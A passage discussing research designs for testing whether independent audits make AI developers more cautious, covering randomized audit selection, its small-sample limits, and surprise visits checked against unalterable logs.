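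The studies that measure a change in inspection or monitoring come from other industries, such as the Indian experiment that doubled factory inspections. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of AI developers. One would be hard to do yet, because almost no developer has been through a series of independent audits, and those that admitted evaluators in 2026 chose to do so. If Anthropic, which gave METR wider access, later turned out to be more cautious than OpenAI, the access might be the cause, or a cautious company might be more willing to grant access.

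A regulator could separate the two by choosing at random which developers to audit more often, but there are very few developers to choose from. With six developers, there are 20 ways to pick three for frequent audits. Even if the chosen three were all more cautious than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Illinois's audits from 2028 won't help much, because every frontier developer will face the same yearly schedule.

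Random timing is more promising because each developer can serve as its own comparison. A regulator could choose the dates of surprise visits at random and use preserved records to compare what a company did shortly after a visit with what it did many months after its last one. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days in a similar way, using satellite data as the independent record. For AI, that record would have to be logs that the developer can't alter, covering which models it ran, which safeguards were on, and how close each training run came to the threshold.
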